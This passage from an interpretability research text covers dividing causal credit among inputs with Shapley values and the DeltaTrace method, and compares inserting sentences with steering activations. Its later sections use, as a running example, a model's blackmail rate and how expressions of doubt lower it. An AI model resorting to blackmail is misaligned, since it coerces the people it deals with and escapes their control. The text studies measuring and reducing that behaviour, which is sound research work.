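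The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages a cause's effect over the possible orders in which the causes could be added. Let $D_A$ be the effect of A alone, $D_B$ that of B alone and $D_{AB}$ that of both. Yuan and colleagues use the version for two causes to divide credit between images and text:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_A + D_{AB} - D_B), \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_B + D_{AB} - D_A)$$

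These shares always add up to the joint effect, but they are 20 points in all three rows of the table. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) criticizes Shapley values in general for not separating these three kinds of contribution. Someone deciding which sentence to remove needs to know which row applies, because removing one sentence eliminates the whole effect in the synergistic case and none of it in the redundant case.

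Applied to the trip example, the same rule averages the two conflicting splits of the 0.94 effect, which gives 0.27 for the direct part and 0.67 for the mediated part. Averaging is a convention, and the resulting shares are no more correct than the original ones, but they don't depend on the order of the edits.

*DeltaTrace* makes a similar choice inside the network. When an attention weight and a value both change, part of the change in their product comes from the two changing together, and the method gives half of that part to each. For example, if the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value from 1 to 3, their product rises by 1.6, from 0.2 to 1.8. The change in weight alone accounts for 0.4, the change in value alone for another 0.4, and the combination for the remaining 0.8. If the method gave all of that 0.8 to the value, the total would still be 1.6, but the scores of the tokens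 behind it would change. A report that a sentence caused 30 percent of an outcome is therefore incomplete unless it also states the comparison used and the rule for dividing interactions.

### Editing text and editing activations

To study how doubt affects a model, a researcher can insert a doubtful sentence or add a direction for doubt to the residual stream. Inserting a sentence can't change the meaning without also changing the words. Adding a direction keeps the words fixed, but it usually puts the network in a state that no text would produce.

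Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. A vocabulary and a maximum length allow only a finite number of prompts, so only a finite number of activation vectors can arise at a given layer. The space of possible vectors is continuous, so adding a random vector to one reachable point has zero probability of landing exactly on another. They show that the same holds for the differences of means typically used for steering. A vector chosen to match another prompt's activation can succeed at one position, but the two runs will almost surely differ at the next. In tests on three models, they also failed to find prompts that reproduced steered activations.

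The theorem concerns exact equality between activations, but two activations can differ slightly and still lead to the same behavior. A prompt can also get a model to write the same words as steering does without producing the same internal state. Computers store activations with limited precision, so the space of activations isn't continuous. The proof means we can't assume that some inserted sentence could have had the same effect as steering, but it gives no reason to doubt that steering reveals what a direction does.

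Swapping cached keys and values between runs is less artificial, since each vector comes from real text. But the combination may still be one that no single text produces. For example, Asvin G. and Lindsey gave a model the words "Think of a food" with the stored keys and values of a request about haggis.

The effect of an activation edit also depends on its strength, which makes it difficult to convert into a share of the outcome. If a doubt direction lowers the blackmail rate by 5 points at one strength and by 30 points at four times that strength, neither number is the contribution of doubt in an ordinary run. A researcher could measure how far the real sentence moves activations along the direction, then apply a shift of that size without the sentence. A blackmail rate close to the one the sentence produces would suggest that much of the sentence's effect comes through that direction.

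Combining the two kinds of edit can also help explain why inserted sentences have less effect than resampled ones. An experimenter could insert an unlikely expression of doubt and reduce the surprise signal at its tokens to the level typical of the model's own sentences. If the sentence then deterred blackmail as much as a likely one does, the network's response to surprise would explain the gap. If its effect stayed weak, and shifts of the same size in random directions also changed little, the sentence's content or fit would be the more probable cause.
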